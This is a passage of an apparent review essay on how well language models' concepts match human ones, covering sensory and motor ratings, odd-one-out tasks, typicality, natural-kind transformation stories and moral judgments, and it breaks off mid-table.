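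The correlation between the models' valence ratings and people's average ratings ranged from 0.78 (PaLM) to 0.93 (GPT-4). GPT-4's correlations were lower for touch (0.76) and for hand and arm actions (0.66). All four models did significantly worse on the 11 sensory and motor dimensions than on the other seven.

Xu, Peng and colleagues also compared the models with individuals. For each dimension, they measured how closely pairs of people agreed, and how closely each model agreed with one person at a time. They then counted the dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model was further from a person than people were from one another:

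| Model | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

This is a lenient standard, since a model that gave the average opinion would match individuals better than they match one another. On valence, all four models matched individuals that well. Failures are therefore more informative than successes, and nearly all the sensory and motor results are failures. Small samples don't explain these failures, because having fewer pairs of people makes a real shortfall harder to detect. The comparison used only 105 pairs for each sensory dimension and 196 for each motor one, compared with 22,730 for each non-sensorimotor dimension.

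Similarity analysis gave less uniform results. For the two OpenAI models, the average match with people was only about 0.02 lower for sensory ratings than for non-sensorimotor ones, but 0.21 lower for motor ratings. For the Google models, the match was more than 0.2 lower for both sensory and motor ratings. All four models were therefore weaker on motor ratings, while the sensory weakness depends more on the model and the measure.

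The gap is between kinds of property rather than kinds of word. The pattern across dimensions hardly changed when Xu, Peng and colleagues corrected for how concrete each word was. A model could therefore judge accurately how unpleasant a knife is but misjudge how much people experience it with their hands. Even so, a model that rates a thing's physical properties poorly may still grasp the category. It might misjudge how strongly people associate gold with touch, for example, and still distinguish gold from pyrite.

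The OpenAI results held up on other collections of human ratings, where GPT-4 scored 0.88 on valence. The Google results were less stable, with PaLM's score on valence falling from 0.78 to 0.44 and Gemini's on arousal from 0.66 to 0.15. All four models had also been post-trained, so the results do not isolate what the models learned from prediction. Xu, Peng and colleagues argue that post-training changed little because the usual method penalizes a model for moving far from its earlier predictions. They could not test this on models whose developers keep the details secret.

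### Sight or size?

One explanation for poor sensory ratings is that a text-only model has no experience of sight, touch or taste. GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini also learned from images. To test whether images had helped, Xu, Peng and colleagues measured how strongly people's ratings on each of the 18 dimensions correlated with their ratings on the visual dimension. The correlation was 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 tended to improve more on GPT-3.5 for dimensions with a stronger correlation, and the strength of the correlation accounted for 70 percent of the variation in improvement. It accounted for 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's improvement on PaLM.

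GPT-4 and Gemini were also newer models, however, and may have improved for other reasons. The rating experiment by Chlapanis and colleagues, published in May 2026, helps to separate these explanations. They gave 21 post-trained models the nouns and the 14 dimensions that Troche and colleagues had used with people. Each model rated every word ten times. The dimensions include morality and polarity, which the researchers group with emotion and thought as "internal". The results for eight of the models show how unevenly the scores change with size:

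| Model | Sensory | Motor | Internal | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.16 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

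(The number before "B" is the number of weights in billions.)

Across all 21 models, internal and social scores stayed between 0.58 and 0.84, while sensory scores ranged from below zero to 0.89. Llama 3.1 was trained only on text, yet its sensory score was −0.16 for the smaller version and 0.73 for the larger one. The version of Qwen 3 8B that can process images scored 0.30 on sensory ratings, while the text-only version scored 0.81. Images may have helped GPT-4, but a model can evidently learn to give good sensory ratings without them.

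Xu, Peng and colleagues found that models match people better on emotional than on sensory ratings. This holds for small models but not for the strongest ones Chlapanis and colleagues tested. Six of these scored between 0.84 and 0.89 on sensory ratings and between 0.73 and 0.79 on internal ones. People's polarity ratings may be noisy enough to account for part of that difference, so the scores do not establish a gap in the other direction.

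Small models also did better on morality than on colour or taste, which is the opposite of what we would expect if evaluative concepts follow more complicated patterns than physical ones. But the smallest models' sensory scores were negative, whereas a model with no information about how things look and taste would score about zero. The negative scores suggest that these models systematically misinterpreted the task, so the scores are poor evidence of what the models had learned.

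The motor weakness persisted, although only one dimension measured it, a word's connection with one's own movement. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12 on this dimension, far below the much smaller Gemma 3 12B. The wording of the statements may be partly responsible. When Xu, Peng and colleagues used the original instructions for sensory and motor ratings, the models replied that they had no biological body, so the researchers asked about "human beings" instead of "you". Chlapanis and colleagues kept statements that begin "I relate this word to". A model trained to deny having a body might disagree with a statement about its own movement even if it could predict a person's answer.

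### What a morality rating measures

Morality is the closest of these 14 dimensions to an evaluative concept. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) used the same item, in which raters say how much they relate a word to "morality, rules or any other thing that governs my behavior". By that standard, "murder" and "honesty" both deserve a high rating, and "curfew" arguably does too. A model could therefore match people's ratings perfectly without distinguishing right from wrong.

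Rating a word also doesn't require applying it to a particular case. Someone can rate "harm" without deciding whether a surgeon harms a willing patient, or rate how strongly "gold" brings colour to mind without deciding whether a lump of pyrite is gold. Both kinds of rating test what people and models associate with a word, but they provide no direct evidence about which cases either would apply it to.

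Kriegmair and Wulff show that correlations can also hide large differences between models. They had ten post-trained models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales and split each rating into parts:

$$y_{ijk}=\mu+\tau_i+\beta_j+\iota_{ij}+\epsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $y_{ijk}$ is the rating that model $j$ gave word $i$ on its $k$th attempt, and $\mu$ is the overall average. $\tau_i$ is the effect of the word shared by all models, $\beta_j$ is the model's general tendency to rate high or low, $\iota_{ij}$ is the effect specific to that model and word, and $\epsilon_{ijk}$ is noise.

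Differences between models in how they rated particular words accounted for only 4.8 percent of the variation in valence ratings, compared with 9.7 to 18.0 percent for the five senses and 34.0 percent for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. Models therefore agree especially well about which words are pleasant. For morality, the models differed unusually widely in their general tendency to rate words high or low. A model that rated every word two points higher would have exactly the same correlation with people's ratings, but anyone using its ratings to decide which words concern morality would pick out many more.

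The models also agreed with one another more than their agreement with people would suggest. Their correlations with human ratings, averaged over the 14 scales, were only 0.48 to 0.67 across the ten models. Kriegmair and Wulff conclude that the ratings partly reflect the models themselves and are not simply noisy copies of human judgments.

### The odd one out

The data on physical objects are more extensive and less artificial. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects, such as a dog, a cat and a hammer, and picks the one least like the other two. The participant decides what "like" means, so the researcher does not have to choose the dimensions in advance. The THINGS database covers 1,854 everyday objects, and 12,340 people have made 4.7 million such choices about them.

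Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, put the same 4.7 million choices to GPT-3.5, which received verbal descriptions, and to Gemini Pro Vision, which received photographs. They then looked for 66 numbers per object that would predict each system's choices. If the lists of numbers for three objects are $x_i$, $x_j$ and $x_k$, the probability that a system treats $i$ and $j$ as the similar pair, and $k$ as the odd one out, is

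$$p(i,j)=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

Many of the resulting dimensions have an obvious meaning, such as animals, food or transport. Of the 66 dimensions, 31 for GPT-3.5 and 42 for Gemini correlated above 0.4 with a dimension found in people. The human set included dimensions for red, white and black, but neither model had any for specific colours.

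The models captured the objects' broader categories better. Du, Fu and colleagues assigned each object to whichever of 18 categories had the average list of numbers closest to its own. This put 83.4 percent of objects in the right category using GPT-3.5's choices, 78.3 percent using Gemini's and 87.1 percent using people's. Guessing would give about 10 percent. Even these early models grouped things into categories such as animals, tools and foods nearly as well as people do, though often on a different basis.

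Both models had been post-trained, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used base models in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, so their study is the best evidence here of what models learn about objects from prediction alone. They gave Llama 3 70B a list of definitions, each followed by the word defined, and then a new definition without its word. With 24 examples, the model gave exactly the right word 89 percent of the time. They recorded the model's activations just before it produced the word and treated them as its representation of the concept.

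They then used similarities between these activations to predict people's odd-one-out choices:

| Method | Correct predictions | Share of the way from guessing to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 0% |
| Static word vectors | 43.5% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.4% | 56% |
| Ceiling set by disagreement among people | 67.7% | 100% |

The model did worst where people had relied on colour or texture. Du, Fu and colleagues had found the same weakness, which fits the idea that language carries little information about either. But the comparison disadvantages the model, because people saw photographs while the model was given definitions. Someone who sees a red kettle may group it with a strawberry, but a definition of "kettle" doesn't specify a colour.

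The base model did well on other physical properties. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used its activations to predict human ratings of properties such as the speed and size of animals. A cheetah, for example, should rank near the top for speed but only in the middle for size. Across 52 category-property pairs, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82, and 48 pairs were above 0.5. The correlation was weakest for the age of clothing. The model also placed 90.6 percent of objects in the right category, but this test mostly involves typical members, so it provides little evidence about whether the model would be uncertain about borderline cases such as bookends.

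More recent models have not closed the gap. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition via Behavior-Derived Semantic Dimensions*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen3-VL, which can process images, on people's odd-one-out choices and on explanations of the property behind each choice. These models predicted between 56.2 and 57.0 percent of new choices, short of the 67.7 percent ceiling that Xu, Zhang and colleagues estimated. Even after training on human judgments, they got only about two-thirds of the way from guessing to the ceiling. A model with 30 billion weights did about as well as one with 4 billion.

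### The same task with emotions

No known study has run the odd-one-out task on acts that differ in cruelty or harmfulness. The closest, *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025), used 2,180 short videos chosen to arouse emotion. Llama 3.1 was given captions of the videos, and Qwen2-VL was given the videos themselves. The models' choices produced clusters for emotions such as amusement, fear and craving, although the task did not mention these categories. A video's emotion was among the three nearest categories for 72.4 percent of videos using Llama's choices and 70.1 percent using Qwen's, compared with 98.6 percent using people's ratings.

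This gap can't be compared directly with the much smaller one for objects, where GPT-3.5 reached 83.4 percent and people 87.1, because the human scores were produced differently. People made the odd-one-out choices for objects themselves, but for the videos the researchers simulated human choices from earlier ratings of 34 emotions. The video categories came from those same ratings, so the human score was bound to be nearly perfect. Human ratings may also be an imperfect standard. In brain scans of five people who had watched the videos, activity matched Qwen's similarity structure better than the structure of the ratings.

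*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) asked people and models to appraise emotional scenarios. Models arranged the emotions much as people did, but they put the categories further apart and gave less varied answers within each one. Representational similarity analysis can miss this because it ranks distances, and stretching them all by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. If models treat harm the same way, they could order acts correctly from harmless to harmful and still give confident verdicts on borderline cases that people disagree about.

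### Describing a word without prompts

In rating and similarity tasks, the researcher chooses what a model compares. Chlapanis and colleagues also had the same 21 models describe words in their own terms, repeating two earlier studies on people. In one, participants gave four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "sympathy", the instructions give the example answers "hug" (something one can see and feel), "friends" (social), "joy" (an internal state) and "sun" (a loose association). The researchers calculated the share of each word's properties in each of these four groups and correlated the models' shares with people's.

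The best model scored 0.38, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Models gave too many verbal associations and too few properties involving emotions and other internal states. Size did not help, since Qwen 3 8B came second while Gemma 3 27B came last with 0.20, behind Gemma 3 4B. The human answers came from a study of German words, but the models received English translations, which complicates the comparison.

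The other study included concrete words, so it allows a comparison. For each word, participants gave five clues that would let a partner guess it. All 21 models matched people better on concrete words (scores of 0.29 to 0.53) than on abstract ones (0.16 to 0.36), whereas the ratings showed the opposite pattern for small models. The study still compares concrete words with abstract ones rather than physical words with evaluative ones, and half of the abstract words name emotions.

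People agreed so well with one another, with reliability above 0.9 for both sorts of word, that noise in the human data cannot explain the low scores. But that reliability belongs to the average of about 30 people, and a model run ten times resembles one person answering ten times more than it resembles ten people. It is therefore useful to ask how well one person would match the group. Turning the Spearman–Brown formula round gives the reliability of a single person:

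$$\rho_1=\frac{\rho_N}{N-(N-1)\rho_N}$$

One person's answers should then correlate with the average of a separate group at $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_N}$. With 30 people and reliabilities of 0.91 and 0.97, this gives:

| | Abstract words | Concrete words |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the group | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| One person against the group | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Best model | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Middle-ranked model | 0.23 | 0.44 |

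By this standard, the best models reach about three-quarters of one person's score on both abstract and concrete words, so the gap between the two disappears. For the middle-ranked model the gap shrinks but remains, with 49 percent of one person's score on abstract words and 63 percent on concrete ones. These estimates are rough and somewhat too favorable to the models, because a person who answered ten times would match the group better than one who answered once.

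The estimates also depend on which reliability figure is used for concrete words, because the paper's appendix gives both 0.97 and 0.92. With 0.92, one person would score only 0.50 on concrete words, and the best model would score slightly higher. The 0.97 figure is more credible because the researchers describe how they calculated it and a second method supports it. There is a smaller discrepancy in the best score on abstract words, which is 0.33 in the main text and 0.36 in the appendix.

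The sorting of properties does not seem to be the problem. Gemini models did the sorting, and the one used for the 293 nouns agreed with a human coder on only 67 percent of the properties. But when the researchers sorted three models' answers by hand, the average score changed by only about 0.01.

### Knowledge or style

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recognize a concept's emotional and sensory side when asked about it, but do not draw on it as people do when describing the concept freely. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average in the rating experiment, 0.76, but scored only 0.17 on abstract words in the guessing game.

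They also looked for the missing information inside two Gemma models, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" out of thousands, each ideally corresponding to one idea. To find promising features, they removed the last word from sentences that made it easy to guess, such as "surprise" from a sentence about friends jumping out of the dark on someone's birthday. They noted which features became active as the model was about to supply the word, then measured these features when the model was about to describe each of Troche and colleagues' nouns.

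For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with people's ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. With about 750 words, even the best of 100,000 unrelated features would reach less than 0.2 by chance. The features also tracked sensory dimensions, including in the smaller Gemma model, whose sensory ratings had correlated negatively with people's. Its poor ratings therefore did not come from a complete lack of sensory information. But the features match the dimensions only loosely. One of the better sensory features responds mainly to food, and one that tracks time seems to respond to advantages and setbacks.

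Artificially strengthening the feature for internal states raised the share of properties about such states in the descriptions by 9.4 percentage points, and strengthening the feature for social content raised the social share by 14.7 points. This is evidence that the features can influence what a model writes, but it does not show how much they influence ordinary descriptions. Chlapanis and colleagues treat the result only as a check that they had labelled the features correctly.

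Another possible explanation is that the models have much the same concepts as people but answer in a different style. The guessing game is a poor test of spontaneous associations, because its instructions ask participants to define the word through clues and not to list whatever comes to mind. A chatbot trained to be clear and informative, as all 21 models were, might well give dictionary-style definitions, which rarely mention feelings. On abstract words, the models also resembled one another more than they resembled people, but this could reflect similar post-training as easily as a shared way of representing concepts.

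The style explanation has its own problem, since the instructions already included sample answers in the human style, such as "feel hopeless" for "dejected". But one or two examples may not be enough to change a model's habit. A better test would give a base model several pages of real participants' answers and let it continue them. If its descriptions then mentioned emotions as often as people's do, and for the same words, the gap would be a matter of style. Otherwise, prediction itself would be the more likely source.

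## Borderline cases of physical categories and natural kinds

A model can describe birds much as people do and still be wrong about whether a bat is a bird. Most experiments on physical categories test such borderline cases only indirectly, by measuring typicality, or how good an example of a category people consider something to be. But typicality differs from membership. People agree that a penguin is a bird, though a poor example of one, but they disagree about whether bookends are furniture.

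### Robins, penguins and the word "bird"

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, tested early base models against ratings that Eleanor Rosch published in 1975. Rosch had asked 209 people how well 565 items exemplified ten categories, such as fruit, tools and birds. Misra and her co-authors' question to the models was how probable the category word is after the item:

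$$\log p(\text{bird} \mid \text{A robin is a})$$

If a model has learned typicality, this figure should be higher for "robin" than for "penguin". The correlations with Rosch's typicality ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. Noise in the ratings cannot explain such low correlations, because it largely cancels out across 209 raters.

Some of the match also came from stock phrases. A program that only counted sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia did nearly as well as the weaker networks. In a second test, Misra and colleagues gave the models a sentence saying that robins can "dax", an invented verb, and measured the probability they then assigned to "All birds can dax". Like people, the models generalized more readily from typical birds than from unusual ones, but again only modestly.

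### Matching clusters, mismatched rankings

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, made a much larger comparison, with 1,049 items and more than 40 models, most of them base models. The items came from two of Rosch's studies and from McCloskey and Glucksberg's study of doubtful category members. The researchers took each item's embedding (the list of numbers by which a model represents a word) both from the input layer, where these numbers are the same in every sentence, and from later layers, after the model had read a sentence such as "This is a robin."

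An algorithm called k-means then sorted the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. The measure of agreement was adjusted mutual information:

$$\mathrm{AMI}=\frac{I(U,V)-E[I]}{\frac{1}{2}\left(H(U)+H(V)\right)-E[I]}$$

$I(U,V)$ measures how much an item's cluster reveals about its human category, and $E[I]$ is the average for random clusters of the same sizes. $H(U)$ and $H(V)$ measure how finely each grouping divides the items. The score is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones.

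The score averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Size made no systematic difference in English, but larger models did better on the researchers' Spanish, German, Italian and Russian translations of the items, perhaps because the smaller models had seen too little text in those languages. The categories also formed early in training, with one 7-billion-parameter OLMo model reaching about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of its 557,000 steps.

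The evidence for the broad match is weaker than these figures suggest. The paper's main text gives an average input-layer score of about 0.45, but its appendix lists only 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and below 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B. Clustering is also an easy test, because it checks whether a model separates fruit from furniture, not from things that are almost fruit. And k-means puts every item in exactly one cluster, so it can't show a tomato as partly fruit and partly vegetable.

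Within categories the match was poor. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name and correlated this closeness with people's typicality ratings. These are some of the results at the input layer:

| Model | Rosch, 1973 | Rosch, 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec (static word vectors) | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
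| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Although Llama 3.1 70B did worse on typicality than word vectors from 2013, it probably does not contain less information about which birds are typical. A more likely explanation is that large generative models do much of their processing in later layers and do not arrange their input embeddings by meaning. But the later layers that produced the best clusters generally did no better on typicality, so the choice of layer is not the whole explanation.

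Asking a model in words can give a more favourable result. In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate how similar pairs of mammals, birds and vehicles are. Its ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.6, and GPT-3.5's at more than 0.4. Similarities computed from the embeddings of a related OpenAI model matched people's ratings relatively poorly.

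However, a model's answers to questions in words also depend on its post-training. When Han and colleagues asked how likely it is that all mammals have some unnamed property, given that one kind of mammal has it, GPT-4's answers did not correlate with people's. GPT-3.5 did better. The researchers suspect that post-training had made GPT-4 less likely to go beyond established facts. Nearly a quarter of a related chat model's answers to such questions mentioned neutrality or the difficulty of deciding. A chatbot's noncommittal answer about a borderline case may therefore reflect caution learned in post-training rather than a vague concept.

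### Do people waste space?

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do, at the cost of nuance. They score a way of dividing $N$ items into groups by

$$\mathcal{L}=\log_2 N-\frac{1}{N}\sum_c n_c\log_2 n_c+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}\|e_i-\bar e_c\|^2$$

where $n_c$ is the number of items in group $c$, $e_i$ is an item's embedding and $\bar e_c$ is the average embedding of its group. The first two terms together give the complexity, the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. With eight items, one big group reveals nothing, two groups of four reveal 1 bit, and eight groups of one reveal 3 bits. The last term is the distortion, which is large when a group contains items with very different embeddings. The weight $\beta$ was 1 in the main analysis. A low total means that the grouping is both simple and tidy.

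The models' clusters always had a lower total than the human categories. Shani et al. conclude that models favour statistical efficiency, while people keep messier concepts because these are more useful for flexible reasoning.

But the comparison is biased against people. Human categories have no embeddings, so they have to be scored with a model's, and k-means chooses its clusters to make the distances in the formula small. The complexity term is also biased, because for a given number of groups it is highest when the groups are all the same size. Rosch's ten lists from 1975 each contain between 50 and 60 items, which gives the human categories almost the maximum complexity for ten groups, about 3.3 bits. That score results from how Rosch compiled her lists rather than how people think. The low typicality correlations are better evidence of a difference between models and people than the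 compression scores are.

### Where warm ends

None of these results shows where a model puts the boundary of a category. McCloskey and Glucksberg's data include people's judgments of membership, but Shani and colleagues did not score how the models classified the doubtful items. No known study has asked a current model whether each item belongs to its category, such as whether bookends are furniture, and compared the model's probabilities with the share of people who said yes.

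The closest substitute is a study of temperature words by Misra and Rayz. They tested a version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They gave it statements such as "It is 70 degrees in the living room" and measured the probability it assigned to various descriptions following from them. For this statement, it gave "cool" a probability of 0.93, "warm" 0.90 and "hot" 0.71. At 0 degrees, it gave "cold" 0.96 and "hot" less than 0.01. The model thus treated the words as overlapping and their boundaries as gradual, roughly as people do.

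A gradual boundary can still be in the wrong place. When the temperature was 50 degrees Celsius, hotter than nearly any inhabited place gets, the model favored "cold" over "hot". When no unit was given, it treated the number as Fahrenheit, presumably because so much of its training text was American. Misra and Rayz collected no human judgments, so their study cannot show how closely the model's curves match people's judgments in the middle of the range.

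### Wings and passengers

Putnam's view of gold implies that knowing a kind involves more than knowing what usually goes with it. Aeroplanes have wings and carry passengers, but only the wings seem to be part of what makes something an aeroplane. Some psychologists have argued that nobody could learn this distinction from associations alone, because the sentences "airplanes have wings" and "airplanes have passengers" have the same form.

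Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested the claim by asking 84 people to rate how true 208 such statements were, from −3 to +3. People rated "airplanes have wings" 2.9, and the rating fell only to 2.6 when the sentence began "Because they are airplanes". For the statement about passengers, the same change lowered the rating from 1.8 to 0.6.

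For six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, Hu and colleagues measured how similar the embedding of "airplanes" was to that of each property. Properties like wings were closer than properties like passengers, but the difference nearly vanished once they adjusted for how common each property is. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions as the human participants. After the same adjustment, GPT-3.5 barely distinguished the two sorts of property, while GPT-4 distinguished them clearly. Hu and colleagues also tested whether the difference was large for the same things in models and people. The correlations were 0.21 to 0.28 for the older models they reported, 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and 0.61 for GPT-4.

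The older models did not answer the question in words, so the change of method may explain some of the improvement. It does not explain the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, because both answered identical questions. Both had been through post-training, but it seems unlikely that human raters spent much time teaching them which properties of aeroplanes are essential. GPT-4's success is therefore fairly good evidence that a model can learn from text which properties are essential to a kind and which merely accompany it.

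### A raccoon dressed as a skunk

The psychologist Frank Keil devised a more direct test of whether people look past appearances. In one of his stories, doctors shave a raccoon, dye it black, bleach a white stripe down its back and sew in a sac of foul-smelling liquid. Young children say the animal is now a skunk, while older children and adults tend to say it is still a raccoon. But in another story, doctors remove the handle and spout from a coffeepot, cut a window in it and fill it with bird food, and people accept that it has become a bird feeder.

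Zhang, She and colleagues, in *You are what you're for*, put stories from Keil and later psychologists to two language models in 2023, fifty times each. One was a small version of GPT-3 and the other was BLOOM, a base model. The scores show how often each model gave the answer that most people had given:

| Story | GPT-3 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Keil's stories of altered animals and objects | 49% | 42% |
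| An animal grows up with another species (two sets of studies) | 19% and 7% | 40% and 27% |
| An animal comes to look and act like another species | 91% | 68% |
| Changes that include a thing's purpose or material | 72% | 2% |

In the stories behind the third row, most people said that the animal had changed species, so a model that judged only by looks and behaviour would have scored well. GPT-3's high score there is therefore not evidence that it used anything else. A model that classified the animals by ancestry would have scored lower, as it would with Hampton's zebra that came to look like a horse.

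Zhang, She and colleagues then wrote new stories for a larger version of GPT-3. In one, scientists try to turn a chicken into a worm. The result looks like a chicken but lays no eggs and only helps to decompose organic matter. Changing a thing's purpose made GPT-3 about 80 percentage points more likely to say that it had become something new, while changing its appearance added only 11 points. For BLOOM, the increases were 15 and 6 points. In further experiments, what a thing was made of mattered more than its appearance but less than its purpose.

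These models followed neither appearances alone nor hidden structure in Putnam's sense. Purpose is a poor guide to natural kinds such as gold, because a cheap alloy can serve perfectly well in a ring, but it may be a good guide to how people think about animals. Earlier experiments found that people still call a bee a bee after surgery has made it look like a spider, as long as it makes honey. *Explanation by essence* found that people explained the features of living things by their purposes, but those of lead, oxygen and platinum by their causes. A model that judged metals by their purpose would therefore probably depart from ordinary usage as well as from chemistry. The new experiments did not test this, because the non-living kinds in their stories were lightning, clouds, the sun and soil.

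Later models seem to handle Keil's stories better. Han and colleagues reported results for two of them. GPT-4 classified the altered raccoon as still a raccoon, citing its genetic makeup, and the altered coffeepot as a bird feeder. GPT-3.5 classified the raccoon as both a skunk and a raccoon. But each model answered each question only once, and Keil's stories are famous enough that GPT-4 was probably trained on discussions of them. Several hundred new stories, with unfamiliar animals and alterations, would be a much better test.

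### Water on another planet

The Twin Earth story raises a similar question about substances, but philosophers have so far used it to argue about models rather than to test them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) suggest in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a word's reference can depend largely on its history among speakers, and that this history would give a model's words their reference too. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) extends Putnam's conclusion to thinkers that work only with text, provided they can refer to anything at all.

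If these arguments are right, a model's word "water" refers to H₂O even if the model would misclassify every sample of XYZ, the Twin Earth liquid. Successful reference is therefore not evidence that the model draws the category's boundary faithfully. An experiment could separately test whether a model sorts substances by hidden structure, for example by describing a metal with the colour, weight and price of gold but a different atomic number, and asking whether it is gold. Putnam's own story would be a poor test, since any large model has been trained on it. No known experiment has systematically tested models on Twin Earth cases or on real lookalikes such as pyrite.

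### Chairs called blomwich

Researchers can also test physical boundaries in image models by altering a picture a little at a time. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues showed that a common type of image classifier relied on texture where people rely on shape. Such a classifier might mistake a cup covered in fur for an animal. These classifiers had learned from human labels, so the finding does not show what models learn from prediction alone. Later researchers found that the bias depends on a network's design and training, and that models that combine images with language rely more on shape. Freiesleben cites texture patterns as an example of predictive features that networks use and people do not.

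*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested five vision-language models. The researchers made pictures of 90 things, including familiar objects, hybrids such as a lion with bird feathers, and invented things. They gave each a nonsense name. A chair, for example, became a "blomwich". They then altered each picture in up to 20 steps by removing parts, adding parts, bending the shape or changing the surface. The models saw the original and an altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the same name. Thirty people did the same for 800 pairs.

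Models and people largely agreed about which alterations matter. Missing or extra parts and a distorted shape lowered both groups' ratings most, while a new texture lowered them much less. The correlations between GPT-4o mini's ratings and people's were around 0.9. But the models kept applying the name well past the degree of alteration at which people stopped. By the tenth step of removing parts or distorting the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6.

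By the last step, people also rated invented objects about two points lower than familiar ones, while the models rated both about the same. Tür and colleagues suggest that people think of a familiar kind as having an underlying nature that stays the same when its appearance changes, and that the models mostly track visual similarity. That fits the data, but people may also have been more forgiving of a damaged chair because they have seen many broken chairs.

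The models' high ratings probably came partly from a tendency to agree. One model, Qwen2-VL, still gave a 6 in 30 percent of cases when shown pairs of completely different objects. A model that agrees to nearly everything will appear to have a very broad concept of a blomwich, whatever it has learned about shape. The five models were also trained on text and instructions, not just images, so their preference for shape does not show how an image model trained only by self-supervision would behave.

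### How high a bar for harm

Models also make errors at the boundaries of physical categories, so an error about harm does not by itself show a special difficulty with values. If a model's embeddings correlated at 0.3 with people's ratings of how cruel various acts are, the result would look bad on its own, but it would be about twice Llama 3.1 70B's result for typical members of everyday categories. Similarly, if a chatbot called too many things harmful, we would need to check whether it also called too many things furniture. A fair comparison has to use the same model and the same kind of question for both kinds of concept, because results for physical categories vary so much with the method.

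There is almost no baseline for natural kinds in the strict sense. Most of the categories in these experiments are everyday ones such as tools, vehicles and fruit, and the best evidence that a model classifies by more than appearance is a single answer GPT-4 gave about a raccoon. We can therefore compare results for harm, with care, to results for everyday categories, but not yet to results for natural kinds such as gold.

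## Borderline cases of harm and wrongness

Researchers have studied models' judgments about right and wrong far more than their judgments about furniture or gold. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, who surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025, note that most of this work checks whether a model matches people on a carefully chosen set of scenarios. Models do well on such sets. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios, from yelling at a waiter to harming someone, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.95. Newer models agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each gave the majority's verdict 88 or 89 percent of the time, while the human annotators agreed with one another 88 percent of the time.

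These results reveal little about boundaries, because most ordinary scenarios are plainly good or plainly bad. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reused 30 of Dillion's scenarios with a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). People's average ratings were all below −1.9 or above 2.3. A rater that could answer only "good" or "bad" would have correlated with those averages at 0.99. The four models in the study scored 0.97 to 0.99, so they could tell clearly ethical scenarios from clearly unethical ones, but these scores don't show where the models draw the line.

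A high correlation can also hide differences in severity. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which 940 people rated 60 situations. The ratings of two OpenAI models correlated highly with people's ratings but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations.

### Shame and shave

Schröder and colleagues then reworded each scenario so that most of the text stayed the same but the meaning changed. They expected models to follow the wording more than the meaning, because training teaches a model to continue similar texts in similar ways. In all, 374 Americans rated either the original scenarios or the reworded ones. The four models rated both sets ten times, with the same instructions as the participants and a few sample ratings. These are some of the average ratings:

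| Scenario | People, original → reworded | GPT-4o-mini, original → reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame / shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
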